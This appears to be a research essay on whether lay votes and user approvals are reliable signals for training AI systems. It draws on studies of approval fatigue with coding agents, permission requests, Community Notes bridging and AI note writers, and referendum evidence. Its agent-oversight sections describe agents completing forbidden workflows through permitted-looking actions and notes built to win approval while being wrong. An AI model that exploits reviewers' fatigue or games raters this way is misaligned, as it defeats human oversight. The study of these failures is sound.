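Programmers who review finished code from AI agents also approve more of it with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' proposed changes to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same months in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in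 general.

The reviewers may have learned that they could trust the agents, or they may have stopped looking closely. Yu and colleagues favour the second explanation because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rose most. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and the study had no measure of whether the code had improved. Even at the end, most reviews didn't result in approval, whereas Claude Code users accept 97% of requests.

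Users report mixed habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". People who stop approving individual steps may still supervise the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but also interrupt it more often.

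### Requests that don't show what will happen

Careful reading helps only if the request contains the information a user needs. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most requests in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. Some ask only whether to allow an action, with no context. A programmer may be able to judge a raw command, but most other people can't.

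Sometimes even an expert can't tell what a command will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe a routine-looking request to build a program. If one of the program's components is malicious, approving the build also lets that component read the user's private login key, and nothing in the request reveals this.

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including deleted data and leaked passwords. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative, so at least six involved both problems. Because the reports describe harm or security flaws, they show how user review fails but not how often.

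An experiment with 80 volunteers gives a better idea of the rate. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked the volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is permitted and the file's name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

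People who saw a conventional request approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions and 91.7% of the safe ones. People who also saw the original instructions and a statement of what the action would do approved 24.2% of the unsafe actions. Better displays don't always help, though. A design in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) made people faster and more confident at checking an agent's work, but not meaningfully more accurate.

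Those volunteers came from social media. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, excluded people who worked in software, so the participants were closer to lay raters. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Every request described the action in plain language. The 34 participants who decided on actions one at a time allowed about 94% of the necessary ones but only 40.3% of the others.

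Lay people can evidently choose sensibly between actions when they understand what they are approving. Most allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight (88.2%), but few allowed a public post saying that the user was away (20.6%).

Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, rather than "allow" or "never". They saw 10.9 requests on average, compared with 18 for the first group, yet they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. The groups aren't fully comparable because people who chose "never" didn't see those requests. Still, showing people fewer requests evidently doesn't guarantee that they will judge them more strictly.

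### Why voters lean towards no and users towards yes

The most likely reason for the contrast is that refusing has different consequences, although none of these studies tests this directly. When a voter rejects a measure, the status quo continues and she has nothing more to do, whereas a user who rejects an agent's request interrupts a task that she wants done. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that such a user is both trying to achieve her own goal with the agent's help and responsible for checking what it does.

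Careful checking may not seem worth the time. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw a conventional request took a median of about 16 seconds to decide. Suppose that one request in 500 is dangerous and that approving it destroys an hour's work. A user who approves everything then loses an average of about 7 seconds per request, which is less than the time needed to check it. If the dangerous request destroys a month's work (160 hours) instead, she loses an average of about 19 minutes per request. But the two kinds of dangerous request may look alike to her.

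Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to take individual actions, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans come up less often, and rejecting one before the work begins wastes less effort. In Yan's simulation, participants lost nothing by refusing unnecessary actions, and the group that judged every request withheld approval from most of them.

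The behavior of the 1,053 testers is harder to explain, because they weren't trying to finish projects of their own. They may have wanted to complete a paid session quickly, or they may have got into the habit of approving after a series of harmless requests. Habit probably also explains part of the difference between voters and users. Voters see a few dozen unrelated measures at most, and a campaign may warn them about the bad ones. Voters also don't reject everything they find difficult, as the high approval rate for the legislature's proposals in California shows.

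For the water plan, this suggests that the residents' default would depend on how the developer asks them. Residents who vote once on whether to build the reservoir would probably behave like voters. A city engineer who can't finish the design without approving hundreds of an AI agent's steps might behave more like a Claude Code user.

### What the defaults do to an approval signal

Suppose 1,000 residents consider the water plan and 300 of them don't understand it. Of the other 700, 62% support it (434 residents) and 266 oppose it. The plan's measured popularity depends on how the 300 who don't understand it respond.

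| What the 300 puzzled residents do | Yes | No | Blank | Yes share of votes cast | Score r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it blank | 434 | 266 | 300 | 62% | 0.49 |
| Vote no | 434 | 566 | 0 | 43% | −0.27 |
| Vote yes | 734 | 266 | 0 | 73% | 1.02 |

If puzzled residents vote no, training favours plans that are simple or familiar. A second plan that is just as popular among those who understand it but puzzles only 100 people would get 558 yes votes out of 1,000 and a score of 0.23. If β, the penalty for moving, is 0.1, a system that started out proposing both plans equally often would, after training, propose the second about 150 times as often as the more complicated one.

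This preference for simplicity is useful if it leads the system to explain a good plan more clearly. But the system could also raise its score by dropping a part that is hard to explain, such as a way of sharing water with neighbouring cities during a drought. If Shulman and colleagues are right about easy reading, it could also gain approval by replacing technical terms with common but less precise words.

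When people approve proposals they don't understand, bad proposals can get high scores. A reward model fitted to the testers' votes would give the dangerous commands a score of about 1.85, compared with 0.49 for the water plan. Training a model directly on the same votes with a method like KTO would make it more likely to produce those commands, because 910 testers approved them and 143 refused. The developer would have to weight each "no" vote more than six times as heavily as each "yes" vote to reverse this.

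Even a high false approval rate leaves some information in the votes. If people approve 97% of ordinary commands and 86% of dangerous ones, a developer with enough votes on each kind can still tell them apart. But the difference shrinks as people tire. After 50 requests, the testers approved about 95% of the dangerous commands, close to the 97% approval rate for all requests in normal use.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that poor oversight could reinforce itself if developers train a system on careless approvals. The system might propose more of the actions that users had failed to check, and users might go on approving them. Salerno and colleagues similarly advise against treating repeated approvals as evidence of lasting preferences, because users may approve out of fatigue.

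### Letting people say they don't know

A developer who requires a yes or no from every rater can't get the result in the first row of the table. The result might instead be 43% or 73%, and the developer couldn't tell from the votes alone that 300 people didn't understand what they were judging. If raters could leave the question blank, the developer would see both the 62% support among people who answered and the 30% who didn't answer. If many raters left it blank, the developer would have reason to rewrite the description and ask again before training on the votes.

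Letting people leave the question blank doesn't solve the problem if the developer discards the blanks. People who are confused may differ from those who answer, so the 62% may not reflect what the confused people would think if they understood the plan. Discarding blanks also rewards the system for confusing likely opponents, which is in effect what happened when the title "Protect Marriage" led some people to abstain. Counting every blank as a no would prevent this, but it would again favour simple plans. A safer rule would be to leave a plan out of training when too many people skip it, and to penalise a system whose plans repeatedly confuse people.

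It would also help to know why people abstain. A rater who doesn't understand the plan needs a better explanation, while one who doesn't care may have nothing to add even with a good explanation. The developer could offer separate answers for "I can't tell" and "I have no preference". Tired raters might choose one of these to finish sooner, but the developer could check whether such answers become more common towards the end of a session.

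## Does adding more raters correct their mistakes?

Even residents who understand the water plan can misjudge whether the reservoir will last through a long drought. Pooling a thousand votes cancels out most of these mistakes if the residents make different ones, but if they all make the same mistake, the pooled vote is little more reliable than a single vote.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet analysed a case where adding voters helps. Voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100%.

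Take three voters who are each right 55% of the time. Their majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has a probability of 0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 57%. Larger groups gain much more, but only if the voters are right more than half the time.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
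|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

The theorem also requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, as Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) explain in their encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems*. The question of whether the reservoir will hold enough water has such an answer, but the question of whether the city should put up with higher charges to get it may not.

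Adding voters can also make the result less accurate when some voters know much more than others. Suppose an engineer judges reservoirs correctly 90% of the time, and the city adds two residents who are each right 55% of the time. The majority of the three is right only about 75% of the time, because the residents can outvote her. It would take about 160 such residents, voting independently, to match the engineer alone.

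### Mistakes that raters share

Residents who vote in secret and never discuss the plan can still make the same mistake if something misled them all. Dietrich and Spiekermann call such influences common causes. The residents may all have read the same summary with a flattering title, been impressed by the same list of citations, or heard the same misleading argument from a chatbot. A simple calculation shows how quickly the resulting correlated error erases the benefit of a large crowd.

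Treat each rater's judgment as the truth plus an error. Every error has the same variance, s², which measures its typical size, and r is the correlation between any two raters' errors. When N errors are added up, the variance of the sum is Ns² from the errors themselves plus N(N − 1)rs² from the pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

s² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

For n independent raters, the variance of the average would be s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters that the crowd is worth:

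n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

If the correlation between raters' votes, r, is 0.1, a hundred raters are equivalent to about 9.2 independent ones, and a thousand to about 9.9. However many raters are added, the equivalent number never exceeds 1/r, which is ten here. Under a standard model of votes with this correlation, a thousand raters who are each right 55% of the time would produce a correct majority only about 62% of the time.

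Ladha (1992) proved in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* that a majority still outperforms the average voter as long as the average correlation between voters stays below a certain limit.

Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a version of the jury theorem that allows for common causes. It assumes that circumstances sometimes mislead people but help them at least as often. Larger groups are still more likely to be right, but even an infinitely large group can be wrong. Its chance of being right is the probability that the circumstances help people, plus half the probability that they neither help nor mislead them.

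Suppose the city's summary of a plan is fair 80% of the time and misleading the other 20%. Each resident has a 60% chance of being right after reading a fair summary and a 40% chance after reading a misleading one. The majority of a huge crowd will then be right about 80% of the time, because it is right whenever the summary is fair and wrong otherwise. The correlation between any two residents' errors is only about 0.026, so a developer who looked at a few pairs of raters would probably not notice it.

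Using more summaries can raise the 80%, but recruiting more residents can't. If ten people write summaries independently and each resident reads one at random, the majority is wrong only when about half the summaries mislead. A very large group of residents would then be right about 98% of the time. The gain disappears if all ten writers rely on the AI system's account of the plan, since they would all miss whatever it left out.

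### Crowds that match experts and crowds that stay wrong

The best evidence for lay crowds comes from fact-checking. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans judged accuracy from only the headlines and opening sentences. The average rating from a small crowd, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. MIT News reported a cost of about $0.90 per story.

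Political balance probably helped because raters from different parties share fewer errors. If errors correlate at 0.2 within a party and not at all across parties, a one-party crowd of any size is no more accurate than five independent raters, while a balanced crowd can approach the accuracy of ten. If the parties tend to err in opposite directions, the balanced crowd does even better.

These raters had an easier task than residents judging an AI system's plan. A headline often gives readers enough information to doubt a false story, and nobody had trained the writers to win over these raters.

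Crowds do badly when the wrong answer feels right to most people. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice versus Estimation* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and colleagues had American football fans bet more than $20,000 over a season on whether the favourite in each game would win by more than a stated number of points. The researchers set these numbers too high, so the underdog was usually the better bet. Most fans still chose the favourites, even when they knew the numbers were too high, and the bias grew as the season went on.

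When fans were instead asked to estimate how many points a team would win by, their predictions were unbiased. For the water plan, this suggests asking residents how many dry years the reservoir would last and comparing their average answer with the number the city needs, because a yes/no question encourages them to go with whichever answer feels right.

Seeing other people's votes creates another kind of shared error. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments on a news website one upvote, gave others one downvote and left the rest alone. The first reader to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Planted downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other readers corrected them.

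A developer can prevent this by hiding the running total until a rater has voted. It is harder to stop raters from hearing elsewhere that a plan is popular.

### Counting the same votes differently

A developer who suspects that the majority is wrong can ask each rater for more information and count the votes differently. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking people for their own answer and for a guess at how others will answer. The developer then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

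Suppose 65% of residents think the reservoir will last through a drought, and they guess on average that 80% of the city agrees. The other 35% have read a survey showing that the rock beneath it leaks. They know that few people have seen the survey, so they guess that 70% of the city expects the reservoir to last. The average guess is 0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 70, or 76.5%. Only 65% said it will last, so "it won't last" is the surprisingly popular answer and is chosen even though only the informed minority gave it.

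Prelec and colleagues found that this method made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. But it assumes that people reason in much the same way and differ only in their evidence. Suppose 10% of residents wrongly believe that the reservoir will poison the city, and know that about 10% of residents believe this. If everyone else guesses that only 2% do, the average guess is about 3%, so the poison theory is more popular than expected and the method selects it. The method also can't help when a plan has a fault that no rater knows about.

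Another approach gives more weight to people who have been right before. If voters are independent and each is right with a known probability p, the best weight for a vote is ln(p/(1 − p)). An engineer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a resident who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the engineer outweighs five such residents but not six. A resident who is right only 40% of the time gets −0.41, which means her yes counts as evidence for no.

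To use these weights, the developer needs to know how often each rater has been right. For fact-checks, finding out might take days. Nobody will know for decades whether the residents were right about a reservoir, so the city would have to score them on questions that can be settled sooner, such as next year's water use, and hope that the same people are good at both.

Bridging rewards approval from people who usually disagree. Suppose a city has 600 residents in the east and 400 in the west, and the two groups often vote differently.

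| | Yes votes in the east | Yes votes in the west | Total | Approval in the less favourable half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 590 of 600 | 30 of 400 | 620 | 7.5% |
| Plan B | 360 of 600 | 240 of 400 | 600 | 60% |

Plan A wins a majority vote, perhaps because it makes the west pay. A simple bridging rule that scores each plan by its approval in the half of the city that likes it less would choose Plan B. This rule removes the effect of errors and interests that only one side has. It doesn't correct a mistake that both sides make, so a summary that misleads the whole city would still distort the result.

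### How Community Notes works

X, formerly Twitter, has used bridging on a large scale. In its Community Notes program, which began in January 2021, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The public sees only notes that score well enough. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar systems.

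At first, X showed the notes with the most helpful ratings. According to Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, contributors tended to favour notes by people on their own side and formed polarised groups. X then switched to a model that separates a note's helpfulness from its political appeal. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula for the rating it predicts that rater u will give note n:

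predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating of helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The term μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n. If both are positive or both negative, their product raises the predicted rating. The note's helpfulness score, i_n, is the approval that the other terms don't explain. The software chooses all these numbers to fit past ratings as closely as possible, without data on anyone's politics, and the viewpoints it finds mostly match the division between left and right.

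Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous (i_u is 0), and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Ninety raters on one side call a note helpful and ten on the other side call it unhelpful. Its average rating is 0.9, but the model can fit every rating with a slant of 0.5 and a helpfulness score of only 0.2, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. A second note averages 0.8 on each side, so its slant is zero and its helpfulness score is 0.5. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that a note needs a score of at least 0.40 and a slant smaller than 0.5 in either direction, among other conditions. X would therefore show the second note, even though the first has the higher average.

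The real model also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that this is like giving every note about nine extra ratings that point to a score of zero. With k real ratings, a note that would score 0.5 with unlimited ratings scores 0.5 × k/(k + 9), so it needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40.

This stops a handful of friends from publishing a note, but it also blocks many notes that raters like. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met every other condition in the main model. About a third would eventually have passed if they had kept getting ratings like the ones they already had. But among older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

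### Accuracy, speed and coverage

The notes that X shows seem mostly accurate, at least where someone has checked. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Matthew Allen and others that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Vaccines are politically divisive, so this is a fairly demanding test, though notes about them have plenty of good sources to cite.

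However, not every note that raters like is a fact-check. In *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) reviewed Meta's notes during the 2026 midterms and observed that amateurs behave differently from professional fact-checkers.

To achieve this accuracy, X rejects or delays many good notes. Laprevotte reports that about 9% of notes become public, on average 26 hours after the post. Mohammadi and colleagues cite another estimate of the delay, 15 hours, by which time a typical post has reached 80% of the people who will ever see it. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. In a test on past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, but the notes that X did publish would have appeared a median of only 0.9 hours sooner.

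Public notes also cover few posts. *Fact-check?* (2026) studied posts that users had asked someone to verify. Depending on the topic, about 49% to 58% of the posts were judged accurate, but only 1.9% (sports) to 5.1% (technology) had a public note. On every topic, though, inaccurate posts got notes more often than accurate ones.

Bridging works least well on divisive subjects. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, said X never showed 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. DiResta (2026) describes a later example in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. When vote totals in the Los Angeles mayoral election changed while the Associated Press was updating its website, influencers claimed this showed that officials were rigging the count against Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, the governor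 and law enforcement all disputed the claim. People and AI systems both submitted notes, but none got enough agreement to appear.

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) cites researchers who think bridging can't moderate the most polarised posts, perhaps by design. If one side rejects a true statement, the model scores the statement as slanted. The same would happen to a sound water plan that the west of the city opposed for a bad reason. A post stays as it was when a note fails, but the city could run out of water without the plan.

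Requiring agreement also lets small groups block a note. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes, and other work showing that accounts can win influence by pretending to agree across party lines. Meta published 6% of the notes its users proposed. According to Laprevotte, the company concluded that the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries.

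Community Notes also keeps a kind of track record for each contributor. She gains standing when her ratings match a note's eventual status, loses it when they don't, and needs enough of it before she can write notes. This rewards her for predicting what the system will decide, so if many raters share a mistake, they gain standing while the raters who recognize it lose some.

### AI systems that write for lay raters

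In September 2025, X admitted the first AI note writer to Community Notes. The program may now be the closest system in use to the one that would draw up the water plan, because an AI system proposes notes, lay people vote on them, and the votes help train it to write the next ones.

AI writers soon won approval more often than people did. In the seven months to March 2026, 18.0% of AI notes became public, compared with 8.9% of human notes, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Among notes on which raters reached a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes became public. Indicator reported that in the first three weeks of May, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all public notes.

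X itself operated most of these writers. DiResta and two colleagues report in *Briefing* (2026), a newsletter item, that six accounts running X's Community Writer software produced 55% of all public notes in September 2026. X had set up the notes program to hand decisions about misinformation to its users. Users still decide which notes appear, but they now mostly choose among notes the company proposes.

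Ratings shape almost every stage of how the Community Writer proposes notes. According to Miller and colleagues, one model first predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note. Two versions of X's Grok model then research the post and write drafts. One of these versions was trained further on what people previously found helpful. Other models reject drafts that seem likely to fail. After submission, another model monitors the votes and can delete a note after as few as three ratings.

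In June 2026, the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes, submitted roughly 40,000 and had about 3,600 rated helpful. Its notes received 22% of all ratings but made up 52% of the notes the public saw. Miller and colleagues present this as an efficient use of volunteers' time, and it is. But raters see only the drafts that other models predict they will like. If a false but convincing draft gets through, it was selected partly to match the raters' tastes.

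Li and colleagues had proposed training AI writers this way in June 2025. A reward model would predict how raters with different viewpoints would judge a note and combine the predictions into a helpfulness score, which would serve as the reward. They warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that seem neutral and well supported but are wrong. They also expected a model trained only on the score to end up writing in a bland, inoffensive style.

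The available evidence doesn't show whether raters prefer AI notes because they are more accurate. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. The advantage was smaller on the left and smallest on the right. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still had a higher average score, 0.21 compared with 0.18. Raters also described them as more neutral and better sourced. All of these results measure approval, and the study didn't separately check whether the notes were true.

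Some of that approval may come from cues that appeal to raters on both sides. R Street found that the typical AI note was 363 characters long, compared with 245 for the typical human note, and that AI notes averaged 2.2 links, compared with 1.4 for human notes. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites a finding that a link to an outside source more than doubles the odds that a rater calls a note helpful. Bridging can't correct for this, because a link may impress both left-wing and right-wing raters even if they haven't opened it. But AI writers often cite Reuters, the BBC and the Associated Press, so their links may in fact be better.

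X has also tried letting raters explain what is wrong. In February 2026 it introduced Collaborative Notes, which an AI system drafts and then revises using raters' votes and written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes. Scores generally rose with revision, and notes that went through more versions gained more. The AI system adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgment. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing anyone could independently check.

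Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes became public, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. The main problem seems to have been too few raters. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer, and only about 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. A city that revised its water plan after each round of objections could lose voters in the same way, and the residents who voted on the final version might not be the ones whose objections shaped it.

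## Where the right answer is known, do lay verdicts find it?

Researchers can apply the independent-quality standard to lay verdicts only where they have a separate benchmark for the right answer. Small, politically balanced crowds did well by this standard when judging news headlines, but few ballot measures or long AI answers allow such a clear comparison, and experts often dispute the benchmark.

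### Fluoride in the water

American cities have voted more than a thousand times on proposals much like the water plan. In 1945 Grand Rapids, Michigan, began adding fluoride to its drinking water to prevent tooth decay. Health officials urged other cities to do the same, and many cities asked their voters first. Chadwick, Lamia and Zaro-Moore, who reviewed the research for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), report that fluoridation lost 59% of 1,009 referendums between 1950 and 1967.

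The usual measure of whether those voters were right is tooth decay in children. Studies published between 1956 and 1979 found 50% to 70% less decay in permanent teeth where the water was fluoridated, so by this measure most of the votes went the wrong way. Opponents also made baseless claims, such as that fluoridation was a communist plot. In Grand Rapids, people complained of rashes and weight gain in early January 1945, but the city didn't add any fluoride until January 25.

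Elected officials followed the experts more often than voters did. From 1980 to 1988, voters approved fluoridation in 36% of 150 referendums, while councils and other public bodies approved it about three-quarters of the time. In the 2000 election cycle, councils and boards approved it in 10 of 11 decisions and voters in 9 of 23. These figures probably exaggerate the difference in judgment, because councils tend to pass the decision to voters once it becomes controversial.

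Voters have sometimes been more favorable to fluoridation. They approved it in 19 of 32 referendums from 1989 to 1994, and the American Dental Association's *Fluoridation Facts* (2025) states that American votes on it succeed more often than not, though it gives no count. But voters in Portland, Oregon, rejected fluoridation by 61% to 39% in 2013, according to Portland Monthly (2025), although supporters spent three times as much as opponents.

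The scientific case for fluoridation has become less one-sided since the 1950s. More recent estimates of the reduction in decay are lower, at 18% to 40%, probably because people now also get fluoride from toothpaste and other sources. A 2024 review by Cochrane, which pools the results of medical studies, estimated that a new fluoridation scheme would prevent about one decayed baby tooth for every four children, and possibly none.

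People also dispute whether fluoride is harmful at the dose used in drinking water. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded with moderate confidence that fluoride exposure above 1.5 milligrams per litre is associated with lower IQ in children. It had too little evidence to say whether the 0.7 milligrams per litre recommended for American water has any such effect. Dentists stress this difference, and ADA News' *Florida second state to ban community water fluoridation* repeats their view that the recommended level is safe and effective. But a federal judge ruled in 2024 that fluoridation presents an unreasonable risk of lowering children's IQ, and MultiState counts the ruling among the reasons to expect more legislation.

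State legislators in Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025, and CareQuest Institute's *2026 community water fluoridation policy state legislative activity* (2026) reports similar proposals across the country this year. AP's *Utah bans fluoride in public drinking water, a first in the US* explains that Utah's law also bars cities from deciding for themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is reassessing the risks too. Its review will cover IQ and damage to tooth enamel, according to NGWA's *EPA completes protocol for assessing fluoride in drinking water* (2026), but as of August 2026 the agency had only decided how to conduct it.

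Whether the voters who rejected fluoridation in the 1950s were wrong therefore depends partly on when someone judges them. On the evidence available at the time, they turned down a large benefit for bad reasons. If the EPA finds harm at 0.7 milligrams, some of them will have been right by luck. Nor does the dental evidence show that a voter was wrong if they accepted it but objected to what opponents called mass medication. A developer who wants to score raters against a known answer would face all of these problems if the raters were judging a water plan.

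### School bonds that barely passed or barely failed

Economists have found a better way to check votes on school buildings, called regression discontinuity. Many American school districts need voters to approve a bond measure before they can borrow for construction. Economists compare districts where a bond narrowly passed with districts where one narrowly failed. If a bond needs 55% to pass, a district where it gets 55.1% is probably very similar to one where it gets 54.9%, and rain on election day could have swapped the results. If the two groups differ a few years later, the bond is the likely cause. Comparing all the districts that said yes with all those that said no would be misleading, since they may differ in wealth and in much else.

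Cellini, Ferreira and Rothstein (2010), in *The Value of School Facility Investments*, applied it to California, using house prices as the measure. A buyer in a district that has passed a bond gets better school buildings and pays the higher property taxes that fund them. If the buildings are worth exactly what they cost, the two effects cancel and house prices don't change. If the bond adds $5,000 in future taxes to a typical house and the house still sells for $2,500 more, buyers value the buildings at $7,500, or $1.50 for each dollar spent.

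The study found that house prices rose after narrow wins, by enough to imply that buyers valued each dollar of construction at $1.50 or more. The researchers accounted for losing districts that tried again and won, because otherwise comparing winners with losers would understate the bonds' effect. They concluded that California's districts were spending too little on school buildings, and that many of the narrowly rejected projects would therefore have been worth their cost.

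This result reflects California's approval threshold as well as the voters' judgment. The state required a two-thirds majority for most of these bonds, and later 55% for many of them. A bond that narrowly failed under the two-thirds rule had the support of nearly 66% of voters. If the project was worth building, the majority had judged it correctly but fell short of the threshold. The finding also applies only to close votes, so it doesn't show whether voters were right about a bond that got 30%.

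House prices are an imperfect measure because they reflect what buyers think of a school, and buyers are lay people too. Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2024), in *What Works and for Whom?*, compared close votes in 29 states using both test scores and house prices. On average, both rose. But spending on basic infrastructure such as heating and ventilation, or on removing pollutants, raised test scores and not house prices, while spending on athletic facilities did the reverse.

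Not every study finds a benefit to learning. In *Investing in Schools*, Martorell, Stange and McFarlin (2016) examined nearly 1,400 bond campaigns in Texas with the same method and found little evidence that they improved achievement. Judged by achievement alone, Texans who voted no gave up very little, though parents might still want sound school buildings.

### Fire protection in Illinois

In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels use fluoridation and Illinois fire protection as evidence against direct democracy. Where Illinois residents could vote on the taxes that pay for firefighters, they tended to keep the taxes low, and firefighters took longer to arrive.

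Response time is a good measure because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But a vote that leads to a slower fire service isn't necessarily a mistake, because residents also kept the money. Suppose $60 a year in extra tax would get firefighters to a burning house sooner and reduce the damage by $20,000. If one house in 300 burns each year, the tax prevents an average of about $67 in damage per house, and a resident should vote for it. If one in 500 burns, it prevents $40, and she should vote against it. She is unlikely to know her district's fire rate, and the comparison leaves out deaths and injuries.

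Districts where residents vote on the tax may also differ from other districts in ways that affect response times, such as how far apart the houses are. The case is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the school bonds, where it was mostly chance that made the two groups alike.

### Policy that follows opinion

The evidence in favour of voters looks stronger, but most of it measures policy against majority opinion rather than a known right answer. Matsusaka compared ten policies with public opinion on each and found that states with citizen-led measures were 18% more likely to match the majority view. Across all the states, policy matched that view only 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. New America adds that the effect is largest where legislators are furthest from public opinion, and that initiatives may change little where the two already agree.

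This finding has had critics. Lascher, Hagen and Rochlin (1996) found in *Gun Behind the Door?* that initiatives made state policy no more responsive to opinion. Matsusaka replied that their method couldn't detect the effect. It tested whether initiatives made policy vary more steeply with opinion across states, but he argued that policy can do so and still be what a state's majority dislikes. His approach, which compares each policy with opinion on the same issue, seems more direct, but it can't rule out that states with initiatives differ in some other way.

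Voters may also be better than legislators at resisting business lobbying. Matsusaka analysed more than 2,600 state initiatives and found that 4% of the successful ones benefited business interests, compared with 16% of measures that legislatures put on the ballot, according to New America's summary.

None of this shows that the policies work. A state can match majority opinion on fluoride and have more tooth decay as a result. Public finances come closer to an independent test, because critics have long predicted that voters would cut taxes, raise spending and leave others with the debt. Matsusaka reports that this hasn't happened. Taxes and spending differ only modestly between places with and without direct democracy, and researchers can't detect any difference in debt. Most of these studies follow many places over time and adjust for differences in population, income and culture. Some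 newer ones use the population threshold above which a town's residents gain the right to hold votes, much as the school studies use the threshold for passing a bond.

The effect is larger in Switzerland, where some cantons, which are roughly like American states, must get voters' approval for big new spending projects. In *Budget Referendums and Government Spending*, Feld and Matsusaka (2003) estimated that this rule reduced spending by about 19% in a typical case. Lower spending could mean less waste or worse services. In *Direct Democracy Matters for Economic Performance*, Feld and Savioz (1997) used a broader measure and found that output per person was about 5% higher in cantons with stronger direct democracy. That is encouraging, but cantons chose their own institutions long ago, and whatever made them trust their voters may also have made them richer.

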